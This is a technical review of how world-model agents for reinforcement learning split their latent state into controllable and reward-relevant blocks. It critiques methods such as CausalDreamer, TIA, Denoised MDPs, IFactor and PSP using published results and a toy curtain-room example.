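*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced the Dreamer 4 agent. The first part of its world model is a video tokenizer, with an encoder that compresses each frame into a small set of vectors and a decoder that turns those vectors back into a frame. During training, the encoder receives each frame with up to 90% of its patches hidden, and the decoder reconstructs the whole frame. The loss combines squared pixel error with a measure of perceptual similarity and doesn't involve actions or rewards. The tokenizer stays fixed after this stage.

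The second part is the dynamics model, a transformer that predicts the latent state of each frame from earlier frames and actions. Training mixes the latent state $V$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde V=(1-\tau)\,\epsilon+\tau V$$

The signal level $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise), and the transformer learns to recover $V$ from the mixture. To generate a frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. Typical diffusion models need 64 or more steps, but Dreamer 4 also learns to take one large step in place of two small ones, so it needs only four.

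For control, the transformer receives extra inputs called agent tokens, which describe the task. The reward model and the policy take these tokens' outputs as input. Agent tokens can use information from every other part of the sequence, but no other part can use theirs, so the task can't directly influence the predicted frames.

Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters, 400 million of them in the tokenizer. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play and improved its policy only in imagination. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it crafted an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time, which made it the first agent to get diamonds after learning from recorded play alone. They found that with action labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model got 85% of the benefit of having them all, as measured by pixel error. It can therefore learn mostly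 from video in which no label separates the agent's effects from other movement.

CausalDreamer starts from a smaller model on the same plan, with 350 million parameters, which Hansen and Wang (2026) built in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, with actions and rewards. They trained the model on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten. Its tokenizer turns each frame of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 vectors of 64 numbers, or 4,096 numbers.

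### What the frozen tokenizer gets wrong

Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, trained probes to predict a robot's action from the latent states of different encoders. Encoders that reproduced pixels accurately did not necessarily make the action easy to recover, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a useful latent state.

Hansen and Wang describe a related failure in which the dynamics model predicts a plausible future that hardly depends on the action. To detect this, they shuffle the actions within a batch and measure how much the prediction error rises. If it rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.

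The tokenizer also fails on unfamiliar scenes. When Hansen and Wang gave it a new maze, it could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. Its reconstruction quality fell from 38.3 decibels on familiar tasks to 17.3 on held-out ones, which means its squared error was over a hundred times larger. A partition added after the tokenizer can't restore walls that the tokenizer has replaced.

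Hansen and Wang attribute these failures mainly to gaps in the training data. Fine-tuning on 50 episodes per task supports this, as it raised reconstruction quality on the held-out tasks to 35–37 decibels, depending on who or what collected the data. CausalDreamer leaves the tokenizer and training data unchanged and tests whether reorganising the latent state helps.

### Four heads on one latent state

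In *CausalDreamer*, a workshop submission from October 2026, Jha, Lukas and colleagues argue that earlier ways of enforcing a partition do not carry over to pretrained video models. TIA, Denoised MDPs and IFactor rely on KL terms or mutual-information constraints, which have no counterpart in a model built on a frozen tokenizer. CausalDreamer adds its blocks in two stages.

In the first stage, four small networks called projection heads each receive all 4,096 numbers for a frame and output a block of 1,024. The heads for the two controllable blocks also receive the last action. A decoder $Q$ has to recover the tokenizer's latent state $v_t$ from all four blocks together, while a reward predictor $h$ receives only the two reward-relevant blocks. With $z_t$ for the four blocks and CE for cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, the loss is

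$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\|Q(z_t)-v_t\|^2+0.1\;\mathbb E\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(z_t^{ar},z_t^{\bar ar}),\,r_t\big)$$

In the second stage, Jha and colleagues freeze the heads and the decoder and fine-tune the dynamics model to predict $z_t$ instead of $v_t$. Both have 4,096 numbers, so the transformer needs no changes. Each stage takes 30,000 training steps.

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) divides the output of a frozen video encoder differently. It first trains a small latent vector to help a decoder reconstruct future video, while also giving the decoder a text description of the task. The vector's limited capacity should make it store mainly what the description leaves out. The method then freezes this vector and removes the description, so a second vector has to supply the missing information from the video. CausalDreamer has no comparable pressure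 to keep information out of a block.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

The action input does little to define the controllable blocks in CausalDreamer. In IFactor, the transition model has to predict the uncontrollable blocks without the action, so those blocks are harder to predict if they store something the agent moves. In CausalDreamer, every head receives the current frame, which already shows what the action did. The head for an uncontrollable block can therefore copy the position of a robot's arm from the frame into its block. The controllable heads don't need the action for reconstruction either, because the frame contains everything they have to reproduce.

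Suppose the tokenizer has kept all four variables of the curtain room and each one goes into exactly one block. Predicting the reward requires the curtain and the weather, so each must be in one of the two reward-relevant blocks. The bird and the plane can go in any of the four. This gives $2\times2\times4\times4=64$ arrangements, and flexible enough networks can reach the same loss with any of them, in both versions of the room. In one arrangement, the weather is labeled controllable and the curtain uncontrollable. In another, all four variables are in the reward-relevant blocks. The blocks could also hold several copies of a variable.

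Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they have no training objective for the action's route and did not test whether the controllable blocks capture the action's effect. A simple check would be to shuffle the actions, as Hansen and Wang did, and measure how much each block's predictions change. The loss also has no penalty for reward information in the reward-irrelevant blocks. Jha and colleagues suggest adding one, such as the mutual information terms in IFactor.

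### Planning results

CausalDreamer plans with the cross-entropy method. The planner samples 256 sequences of 32 actions, adds up the rewards that the model predicts for each, keeps the best 32 sequences and draws new samples around them. After four rounds, the agent carries out 16 actions and plans again.

Jha and colleagues ran 20 episodes per task, using the same 20 random seeds for both main models. They scaled the returns so that random actions score 0 and the best expert demonstration scores 1. Ten tasks came from the training data, six changed one thing about a familiar task, and four were new environments. The table gives mean scores.

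| Tasks | Pretrained model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (10) | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Changed (6) | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Changed: new background (2) | 0.088 | 0.246 |
| Changed: new object (1) | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| Changed: new maze layout (3) | 0.432 | 0.377 |
| New environments (4) | 0.028 | −0.055 |

On the familiar tasks, both models perform much closer to random actions than to an expert, and neither is useful in the new environments. CausalDreamer did worse than the pretrained model in all three new mazes, by 0.020 to 0.120. The tokenizer redraws unfamiliar walls, which may hurt both models' performance there, but this can't by itself explain the difference because both models use the same tokenizer.

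The gain on familiar tasks is small and uneven. CausalDreamer scored higher on six tasks and lower on four. One task, turning an object with a robotic finger, accounts for about 70% of the total gain. Without it, CausalDreamer would average 0.195 and the baseline 0.187.

Jha and colleagues report no significance tests. Paired t-tests on their published task scores give p-values of about 0.36 for the familiar tasks and 0.34 for the changed ones, so differences this large could easily arise from the choice of tasks. These tests are crude because they ignore variation between episodes of the same task. Individual scores are also hard to interpret. CausalDreamer scored 0.222 at pushing a banana absent from its training data, but only 0.072 at pushing the cube it was trained on. Better separation of the latent state wouldn't explain this gap, though the banana may be easier to push.

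CausalDreamer also had more training than the pretrained model. To check whether this explained the gain, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned a matched control for 30,000 steps on the original latent state. It scored 0.167 on the familiar tasks, slightly below the pretrained model, so extra training of the dynamics model alone probably didn't produce the improvement. However, this score covers only the first ten seeds, and they didn't test the control on the changed tasks, where CausalDreamer's gain was larger.

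The control also lacks CausalDreamer's projection heads and their reward training, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of the partition. A model with the same heads, all receiving the action and contributing to the reward prediction, would show whether dividing the latent state mattered.

### Changing only the background

The most direct evidence about the blocks comes from a test on two tasks, catching a ball in a cup and turning an object with a finger. Jha and colleagues rendered each episode twice from the same simulator states, with different colours for the background and floor. They encoded both versions and measured where their latent states differed, using 10 seeds per task and 96 steps per episode.

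| Share of the change in the reward-irrelevant half | Original latent state | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and ball | 44% | 79% |
| Finger | 46% | 74% |

The original latent state has no reward-irrelevant half, so its column shows the share of the change in the matching positions. The change was spread almost evenly across the original state, while CausalDreamer moved most of it into the intended blocks. The remaining 21% and 26% reached the reward-relevant blocks.

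These shares measure the size of a change, not the amount of information in it. A small shift could still be enough for a probe to identify the background. The shares also depend on the scale of each block, which the loss doesn't fix. If the researchers computed them from squared differences, halving every number in the reward-relevant blocks would reduce those blocks' share from 50% to 20%. The decoder could undo the halving, so the blocks would still hold the same information.

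Changing something that affects reward, such as the ball's position, would help settle this. If most of that change also appeared in the reward-irrelevant blocks, the 79% would be weak evidence of separation. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether reward-relevant content stays in its own blocks. They also tested only colour changes, which are a milder distractor than a moving video.

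### Why planning does not run through the partition

Even a perfect separation in the encoded frames would not constrain the planner. The partition applies in the first stage of training, where the action enters two heads and the reward predictor receives two blocks. During planning, the agent encodes the current frame and up to 24 earlier ones into the four blocks. The transformer then predicts future blocks using the same connections as before the partition, so the action can influence its predictions for all four blocks, including the two labelled uncontrollable.

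The planner doesn't use the restricted reward predictor $h$ either. It uses the transformer's own reward head, which takes its input from the agent tokens and so can use information from every block. Even if the background colour is mostly encoded in a reward-irrelevant block, it can still change the predicted reward and therefore the chosen action.

In version B of the curtain room, this would protect the agent from a badly sorted partition, because the reward head could use the weather wherever it was stored. It also means putting the plane in the right block would not stop the planner from reacting to it. In *CF-JEPA*, by contrast, the planner uses only the controllable block.

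The new latent state could still improve planning. The dynamics model minimises squared error over all 4,096 numbers, and half of them now belong to blocks trained to predict reward. Errors in task-relevant information may therefore count for more in training than they did with the original latent state. This benefit would come from reward training and would not require the planner to treat the blocks differently.

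As a next step, Jha and colleagues propose an attention mask that would restrict the action and the reward head to the appropriate blocks. But the projection heads are already frozen when the dynamics model trains, so the mask could not move information that was stored in the wrong block. If the curtain's position were stored only in an uncontrollable block, the masked model could no longer predict what happens when the agent opens the curtain.

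*Dueling World Models* avoids fixed blocks by subtracting the average prediction over actions from the prediction for each action, which cancels whatever is the same for every action. The method works on frozen models because it changes only how their predictions are used. In the curtain room, the difference would keep the actions' effects on the curtain and the bird but cancel the weather's own movement, so a planner that used only this difference would lack the information it needs in version B.

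## Tests with distractors the authors did not choose

The developers of these methods usually chose the distractors for their own tests, most often a video behind the agent. Other researchers have since tested some of these methods with different distractors, such as a second robot that looks like the agent or a background that changes with the agent's actions. Returns often fell sharply, but a low return does not prove that the partition is wrong.

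Suppose an agent in version B of the curtain room earns 0.10 per step, as it would by always opening the curtain. The partition may have wrongly left the weather out of the block that the policy reads, in which case more policy training won't help. Or the weather may be in that block, but the policy hasn't learned to respond to it. The return is the same in both cases. Nor can researchers infer from a high return that the partition is right, because an agent with an undivided latent state can earn the full 0.25. They have to examine the latent state itself.

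### Measuring denoising apart from return

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, did this for methods based on bisimulation metrics. These methods have no blocks, so the test is whether two images that differ only in the distractor get the same latent vector. For each image from the agent's experience, the researchers made 16 positive examples with the same task-relevant state but different noise. They also drew 16 negative examples at random from the agent's experience. If Pos and Neg are the average latent distances to the two kinds of example, the denoising factor is

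$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{\mathrm{Neg}-\mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg}+\mathrm{Pos}}$$

The score is 1 if changing the distractor doesn't move the latent vector at all, and 0 if it moves the vector as much as switching to another image chosen at random.

Suppose an encoder in the curtain room stores the curtain, the weather and the plane each as 0 or 1 with equal probability. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, redrawing the plane moves the vector by 0.5 on average, and two random images are on average 1.5 apart. The denoising factor is $(1.5-0.5)/(1.5+0.5)=0.5$. If the encoder drops the plane, the factor rises to 1. If it also drops the weather, the factor stays at 1, although in version B the agent can no longer earn more than 0.10. The denoising factor detects distractors in the latent state, but it doesn't show whether the latent state is sufficient for control.

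Luo and colleagues compared five metric methods, including DBC, MICo and SimSR, with SAC and DeepMDP, which have no metric loss. They used 370 combinations of control task and noise, with 12 training runs per combination when agents received physical states and 5 when they received images. DBC consistently did worst. SAC and DeepMDP, which earlier papers had often overlooked, were strong competitors.

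The usual test, with grey-scale video in the background, was also easy. For SAC and DeepMDP, it was not much harder than a plain background. The hardest image setting was random noise drawn separately for every background pixel. Fu and colleagues had found that Dreamer performed much better with white noise than with video, so the difficulty of a distractor depends on the agent.

An ordinary agent's encoder learns from several losses, so the denoising factor can't be used to tell which loss removed the noise. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a separate encoder on a metric loss alone, while a SAC agent with its own encoder collected the data. On six tasks, the metric losses removed some noise, but less than a self-prediction loss, which trains the latent state to predict the next latent state. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement.

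Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in the latent vector to a common range, made more difference. It raised DeepMDP's average return on these tasks from 364 to 790, about the same as SimSR's 776. Some of the gains that earlier papers attributed to bisimulation metrics may therefore have come from other parts of the agents.

These results cover both returns and what the encoder represents, but only for distractors that evolved independently of the agent and didn't affect reward.

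### A second robot that looks like the agent

*AD3* (Wang, Wan et al., 2024) adds a recording of a similar robot to the picture, next to the one the agent controls. This second robot is unaffected by the agent's actions and has no effect on reward, so it doesn't violate the formal assumptions of TIA or Denoised MDPs. But TIA's training loss, which trains the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image, works best when distractors fill most of the picture, and the second robot takes up no more space than the first.

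The researchers ran four control tasks with four seeds each. With the second robot present, the original Dreamer did better than TIA, Denoised MDP and DBC. The researchers suggest that Dreamer keeps all the useful information because it encodes everything in the image. TIA's returns varied widely between runs, but returns alone can't show whether its partition was wrong. The evidence against Denoised MDP's partition is more direct, because its decoded blocks didn't show the intended separation on most tasks.

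A further experiment shows how such a partition can go wrong. In AD3, as in TIA, a task model and a distractor model reconstruct the image together through a mask, but AD3 omits the adversarial loss. The task model always receives the agent's action. On Cheetah Run and Walker Run, Wang, Wan and colleagues varied the action that the distractor model received and decoded each block of the latent state.

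| Action given to the distractor model | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent's action | The two robots swapped blocks |
| None | Most information stayed in the task block |
| The second robot's true action | Each robot was in the correct block |
| An action inferred by AD3 | Each robot was in the correct block |

In the first two results, the partition is clearly wrong. When both models receive the agent's action, swapping their contents changes only the reward prediction part of the loss, and the reward is a single number per step. When the distractor model receives no action, the loss does not favor moving the second robot out of the task block. That block, like the block $x$ of a Denoised MDP, can also hold things the agent cannot control.

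TIA gives the agent's action to its distractor model, while Denoised MDPs give no action to their uncontrollable block. The variants in this experiment lacked TIA's adversarial loss and the unequal KL weights of Denoised MDPs, so they test the choice of action input, not the two methods as a whole.

In practice, nobody gives the agent a list of the distractor's actions. AD3 infers them with two networks:

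$$\hat a_t^-=G(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t,\hat a_t^-)$$

The first network compares two successive states and outputs a small discrete code, $\hat a_t^-$. The second predicts the next state from the current state, the agent's action and this code. The code is too small to hold a copy of the next state, and the agent's action already accounts for the agent's movement, so the code is most useful if it describes the remaining changes. As a check, the researchers combined codes from one recording with the agent's actions from another. In the predicted video, the second robot moved as it did in the recording that supplied the codes, and the agent moved as it did in the one that supplied the actions.

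In version B of the curtain room, AD3 could move the weather into its distractor model through the same trade-off as a Denoised MDP. The code would describe changes in the weather, so the distractor model could predict them with almost no KL. Unless the loss exempts some KL, this move lowers the KL by 0.33 nats per step and raises the reward loss by only about 0.06, again assuming a reward variance of 1.

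### A background that depends on the last action

Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, built a background that is complex, completely predictable and useless. It consists of 2,500 images, each a 16 by 16 grid of randomly coloured squares. The time since the start of the episode (625 values) and the first component of the agent's last action (rounded to one of 4 values) determine which image appears. The researchers compare the background to a dancer's shadow, which moves with the dancer but doesn't help with the dance.

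This background is one-step controllable but not reward-relevant, like the bird in the curtain room. It causes a different problem for each way of sorting information:

- Separation by controllability alone has no reason to discard it, because it reveals part of the last action.
- TIA may have to keep it in the task block, as with the bird, if the agent's actions correlate with reward.
- In the two-part Denoised MDP, storing it in $x$ adds almost nothing to the KL penalty, because the time and the action determine it. In $y$, each new image would cost $\ln 4=1.39$ nats before weighting if the four action values are equally common, so the loss favours the wrong block.

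Hutson and colleagues' comparison does not include IFactor, which has a separate block for things that the agent controls but that don't affect reward. The table gives mean returns on Cheetah Run over three seeds, with standard deviations for the action-driven background. DrQ-v2 has no world model, and PSP (Policy-Shaped Prediction) is Hutson and colleagues' own method.

| Agent | Plain background | Driving video | Action-driven background |
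|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 ± 46 |
| TIA | 774 | 549 | 200 ± 204 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 397 | 7 ± 4 |
| DrQ-v2 | 736 | 364 | 565 ± 36 |
| PSP | 712 | 409 | 383 ± 24 |

DrQ-v2's result shows that the images still contain enough information to learn the task. DreamerV3's reconstructions reproduced the coloured squares accurately, but the cheetah was blurred or missing, especially when the outcome of a movement was uncertain. Denoised MDP's reconstructions had the same fault. If the cheetah is missing from the entire latent state, the problem is more than a wrong partition, because dividing the state differently can't recover it. These reconstructions don't show which block of the Denoised MDP stored the squares, so they don't test the prediction that it would be $x$.

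This experiment shows only that TIA scored low. The standard deviation of its return is larger than the mean, so some runs may have separated the background much better than others. All agents used their default settings, whereas the Denoised MDPs paper had tuned $\beta$ for each task with distractors. TIA's return of 7 may therefore understate what it can do.

### Weighting the image by what the policy uses

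PSP has no blocks. It changes DreamerV3's reconstruction loss so that errors count for more in the parts of the image that influence the policy. It first adds up the components of the policy's average action to get one number, $a$, and computes how much $a$ would change with each pixel $x_j$. These values are noisy, so a pretrained segmentation model divides the image into objects, and every pixel in an object $S$ gets the object's average:

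$$W_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

PSP rescales the weights to average 1, then mixes 90% of this weighting with 10% of a uniform one. Without the uniform part, training can get stuck, because a poor policy gives high weights to the wrong objects and a poor world model then prevents the policy from improving.

In version B of the curtain room, the optimal policy responds only to the weather. PSP would therefore give the curtain only the uniform part of its weighting, a tenth of the curtain's weight in DreamerV3, although the agent needs the curtain to learn in imagination. In version A, the policy "always open" responds to nothing, so PSP gives all pixels equal weight and its reconstruction loss is the same as DreamerV3's.

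PSP also trains a small network to predict the last action from the encoded image, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. The world model already receives the action directly, so the encoder doesn't need to extract it from the image. The method is closely matched to the distractor that Hutson and colleagues built. This addition alone raised DreamerV3's return from 158 to 324, close to three quarters of PSP's full gain. Policy weighting with segmentation but without this network reached only 231.

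The action-driven background is therefore an outside test for TIA and Denoised MDP, but not for PSP. Even with this background, only one of PSP's three runs learned a successful policy on the harder Hopper Stand task. None of the twelve runs of the other agents with world models succeeded. With driving video on the same task, PSP averaged 418, TIA 201 and Denoised MDP 13.

### Photographs of real rooms

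*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* compares agents on two robot tasks with photographs of real homes in the background. The environment picks one of 90 scenes at the start of each episode. Because the scene then stays the same, it is another predictable distractor. After the first few images, a Denoised MDP incurs little KL penalty for keeping the scene in $x$, as with the ball in Reacher Easy.

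The table gives mean returns and standard deviations after 100,000 training steps. The paper's own agent combines a bisimulation loss with randomly masked images.

| Task | TIA | Denoised MDP | The paper's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift Cube | 274 ± 173 | 155 ± 71 | 284 ± 85 |
| Turn Faucet | 47 ± 23 | 71 ± 27 | 278 ± 97 |

TIA did better than Denoised MDP at lifting the cube and worse at turning the tap, so these results don't show that either way of dividing the latent state is better. They also give little support to the paper's remark about Denoised MDP's high variance, because TIA's returns varied more in absolute terms on Lift Cube and more relative to the mean on both tasks.

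The results for TIA and Denoised MDP come from three seeds each, and the researchers copied them from an earlier paper, so they are not an independent replication. The comparison also includes no check of what the two methods' blocks contained, so the low scores could come from a wrong partition, a weak policy or too little training.

### When the actions are missing

A model that learns from ordinary video usually has no record of the actions, so it has to infer which changes the agent caused. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works when other things move too. They started from LAPO, a model in which one network infers a latent action from two observations and another uses it to predict the second observation from the first. The agent's action is the simplest explanation for most changes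 when there are no distractors, but when there are, a latent action that describes the background can reduce the prediction error more than one that describes the agent's action.

Suppose a latent action in the curtain room can store only one bit. If the plane's movement changes more pixels than the curtain's, the model may store the plane's movement and lose the action. A tighter limit on information, which is meant to keep distractors out, could therefore remove the action instead.

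The researchers collected 5,000 episodes for each of four control tasks, with background videos, a shaking camera and changes in the robot's colour. They measured the quality of the latent actions by how well a linear probe could predict the true actions from them. Their modified model, LAOM, removes image reconstruction, compares observations up to ten steps apart and enlarges the latent action from 128 to 8,192 numbers. Together, these changes improved the quality of the latent actions eightfold but only roughly doubled the agents' performance.

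A probe can show that the latent action contains the true action, but it can't rule out that much else is in there too. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that the large latent actions also described the background, which made them harder to imitate. When they gave the model the true actions for about 2.5% of the data during training, performance more than quadrupled on average, reaching 44% of the score of a policy that imitated the full set of labelled actions.

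Despite this improvement in performance, the latent state still contained information about the distractors. The researchers trained decoders on the models' observation representations and could reconstruct the background videos well, with or without the added labels. An inverse dynamics model removed distractors better, discarding both the background and the robot's colour.

But when the researchers tested both models on background videos that neither had seen, the inverse dynamics model predicted actions less accurately than LAOM with labels. The inverse dynamics model had trained only on the labelled episodes, which contained fewer backgrounds, while LAOM had also trained on all the unlabelled video.

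## Whether a partition explains what the agent does

Probes and decoders can show what information a latent state contains, but not which of it changes the agent's actions. The curtain room is small enough to work this out by hand and compare the result with every method. The table lists the information that reaches the policy (or the planner in CausalDreamer), assuming each model fits the room exactly and keeps every variable whole. The last row shows what the optimal policy depends on.

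| Method | Version A: $r=c+w$ | Version B: $r=cw-0.4c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, CausalDreamer | All four variables | All four variables |
| Exact bisimulation | Curtain, weather | Curtain, weather |
| TIA, random actions | Curtain, weather, bird | Curtain, weather, bird |
| TIA or on-policy bisimulation, constant action (always open in A, always close in B) | Weather | Nothing |
| Denoised MDP, two-part | Curtain, bird | Curtain, weather, bird |
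| Denoised MDP, three-part | Curtain | Curtain, weather |
| Controllability alone (AC-State) | Curtain | Curtain |
| IFactor | Curtain, weather | Curtain, weather |
| **The optimal policy depends on** | **Nothing** | **Weather** |

No method matches the last row in either version. The row for a constant action is the exact reverse of the last row, since it includes the weather in version A, where the agent doesn't need it, and omits it in version B, where the agent needs only the weather. Six rows include the weather in version B and so let the agent earn the full 0.25 per step, but all six also include the curtain, which the optimal policy doesn't respond to.

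Wang and colleagues claim, in introducing their version of the scene, that the optimal actions depend only on controllable, reward-relevant information, since the best plan is always to open the curtain. But an agent that always opens the curtain doesn't need to look at it first, so its actions don't depend on the curtain's state either.

### Why methods keep more than the policy responds to

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman classified ways of merging states by what the merged states must have in common. Their paper *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* restates the five types and the guarantees that come with them. Some types use action values, which are the expected returns from taking a given action in a state and then following a given policy. The table applies the coarsest grouping of each type to the sixteen states of the curtain room.

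| Merged states must share | Groups in A | Groups in B | Is planning with the groups always optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Action values under the optimal policy | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| The best action and its value | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| The best action | 1 | 2 | No |

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Li and colleagues proved the types form a hierarchy. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) places bisimulation at its fine end and grouping by optimal action at its coarse end. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) illustrates bisimulation with a room of dirty dishes. The grouping tracks the location and dirtiness of the dishes but ignores the wallpaper. Even this can be more detail than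 a robot needs to choose its next action. If the best plan is always to wash the nearest dirty dish, the robot doesn't yet need to know the state of the others.

In the curtain room, the first four types all separate the four combinations of curtain and weather, because each combination has a different optimal value. Only the last type ignores these differences. It merges all sixteen states in version A and leaves one sunny and one cloudy group in version B, which matches exactly what the optimal policy depends on in each version.

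A method that kept only this information could leave the agent unable to learn. Q-learning on merged states repeatedly moves its estimate for the current group and action towards a target:

$$Q(\phi(s_t),a_t)\;\leftarrow\; r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\phi(s_{t+1}),a')$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the group that contains state $s$. Suppose the groups in version B are "sunny" and "cloudy". The current reward depends on where the previous action left the curtain, and the next weather doesn't depend on the current action. The target is therefore the same on average for "open" and "close", so Q-learning can't determine which is better. The latent state contains everything the optimal policy depends on, but the agent can't learn that policy this way.

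Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work in such cases. Policy search compares the returns of whole policies, so it could find that "open only if it is sunny" earns 0.25 per step and "always close" earns 0.

Their own example shows the same gap with a variable that is both controllable and reward-relevant. In a small grid world, the agent can move around, advance a colour or advance a counter. Advancing the colour costs more the higher the colour already is, while advancing the counter always costs the same. Walsh and colleagues determined which variables three of the five types need:

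- The action values under the optimal policy depend on the colour and both coordinates of the agent's position.
- The best action and its value depend on the two coordinates.
- The best action depends only on the horizontal coordinate.

The agent controls the colour, and the colour affects the reward for one action, so a perfect partition would put the colour in the controllable, reward-relevant block. The best action and its value don't depend on the colour, but planning with the horizontal coordinate alone produces a suboptimal policy.

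There is also a practical reason to keep more information in the latent state. Rewards and transitions are in the recorded data, but a method can determine the best action in each state only after solving the task. Walsh and colleagues accept this requirement because they first solve a set of source tasks and then reuse the resulting abstraction on new ones. A world model has to learn its latent state before the best actions are known.

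### The case that a partition only reflects its objective

A sceptic could conclude from these results that a partition describes the training objective rather than the agent, because the partition can change for several reasons while the world and the optimal policy stay the same.

The choice of penalty weights can move the weather out of a Denoised MDP's $x$ in version B. Tripling all rewards can move it back, even though this doesn't change the optimal policy.

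The timing of rewards also affects what bisimulation keeps. In the curtain room, the reward depends on the curtain's current position. If the reward for each action were instead the expected reward at the next step, the current position would no longer affect any future reward, and bisimulation would keep only the weather in both versions. The optimal policy would not change in either version. In version B, the policy depends only on the weather, so bisimulation would keep exactly what the agent needs. In version A, bisimulation would still keep the weather, which the agent doesn't need.

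A label can also depend on the time horizon used to define controllability. IFactor classified the pole in cart-pole as uncontrollable only because the agent's push took one extra step to affect it.

Two methods can partition the same scene differently even when the reward is the same. On the robot desk, Wang and colleagues' model kept the television's green hue in $x$, while in Liu and colleagues' experiment IFactor labelled it reward-irrelevant. These results suggest opposite answers to whether a robot trained on this desk looks at the screen.

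The policy that gathers the data can change the split as well, as the row for a constant action shows. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, build this dependence into their definition of a good abstraction. They weight each state by how often a policy $\pi$ visits it, with later visits discounted:

$$d^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf 1[s_t=s]\Big]$$

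The term $\mathbf 1[s_t=s]$ is 1 if the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a simplified model's errors in rewards and transitions, weighted by the visits that $\pi$ makes in that model, are at most $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$. The error in the policy's expected return is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_r+\frac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\,\varepsilon_p\Big)$$

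where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of a state. If an agent in version B starts with the curtain closed and always closes it, states with an open curtain have zero weight. A model can be completely wrong about the rewards in those states and still predict this policy's return exactly. The bound gives no assurance about a policy that opens the curtain.

Mustakim and Lehnert accept this drawback in return for a smaller set of abstract states. In their example, an agent on an infinite grid is told only whether its last move brought it closer to a goal. However far away it starts, it can find the goal in near-optimal time by reducing its history to one of eight movement directions. They argue that such a compact abstraction allows an agent to handle larger tasks than those it trained on.

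### Why relative does not mean arbitrary

We should expect some of these changes in an explanation. An agent trained on version A behaves differently from one trained on version B, so an explanation that is the same for both must leave something out. AC-State's latent state, for example, leaves out the weather.

The policy that collected the data can also be part of the explanation. An agent that has always closed the curtain has never received a reward that depends on the weather. If its latent state omits the weather, that state may accurately describe what the agent has learned, even though it describes the task poorly.

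If the agent learned its policy from $x$ in a Denoised MDP, the penalty weight $\beta$ helped shape the agent. If $x$ excludes the weather, for example, the agent can't respond to it. But if a researcher fits a Denoised MDP to recordings of a finished agent, the agent's behaviour can't depend on the researcher's choice of $\beta$. The researcher could refit the model with several weights and discount any assignment that changes between them.

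Under their assumptions, the AC-State theorem shows that the data determine the controllable state up to relabelling, and the IFactor theorem shows the same for its four blocks. The 2026 work on identifiability adds that this can fail if the policy explores too little. When the assumptions hold and the policy explores enough, a recovered partition describes real features of the environment and its reward.

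The partition still doesn't describe the policy. IFactor's theorem concerns how actions, latent variables and rewards influence one another, and does not constrain which variables a trained policy responds to. Both versions of the curtain room have the same four blocks under IFactor's definitions, but their optimal policies differ.

Recovery also helps with explanation because it gives researchers variables they can change separately. In the earlier example of the cup and the knife, changing the mixed variable $u$ moved both objects, so an agent's reaction would not reveal which one mattered. With a recovered partition, a researcher could move one object at a time.

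### When the policy reads only the kept block

How much a partition explains depends on how it is connected to the policy. In TIA, Denoised MDPs and IFactor, the policy computes its action from the kept block $x_t$ alone, so changing the rest of the latent state while holding $x_t$ fixed can't change the action. This follows from the agent's design and needs no experiment to confirm it.

The guarantee limits what the policy can respond to, but the policy may ignore much of what it receives. In version A, the three-part Denoised MDP passes only the curtain to the policy, and the optimal policy ignores it.

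The guarantee also concerns blocks, not the objects that their labels refer to. Information about the plane can affect the action if it gets into $x_t$, and the encoder of a Denoised MDP offers two routes. With $p$ for the encoder and $q$ for the transition model, as before, the two components have different inputs:

$$\text{encoder: } p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},y_{t-1},z_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1})\qquad \text{transition model: } q(x_t\mid x_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

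The direct route is the current image $o_t$, which shows the plane. The encoder can copy the plane from the image into $x_t$, and the policy can then react to it. The other route goes through memory:

1. At time $t-1$, the encoder stores the plane in $y_{t-1}$, where it belongs.
2. At time $t$, the encoder uses $y_{t-1}$ as one of its inputs when it computes $x_t$.
3. The policy chooses its action from $x_t$, which may now contain the plane's earlier position.

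This second route could matter even if the plane had just left the image. The policy could also combine information from this route with the image to infer which way the plane is moving.

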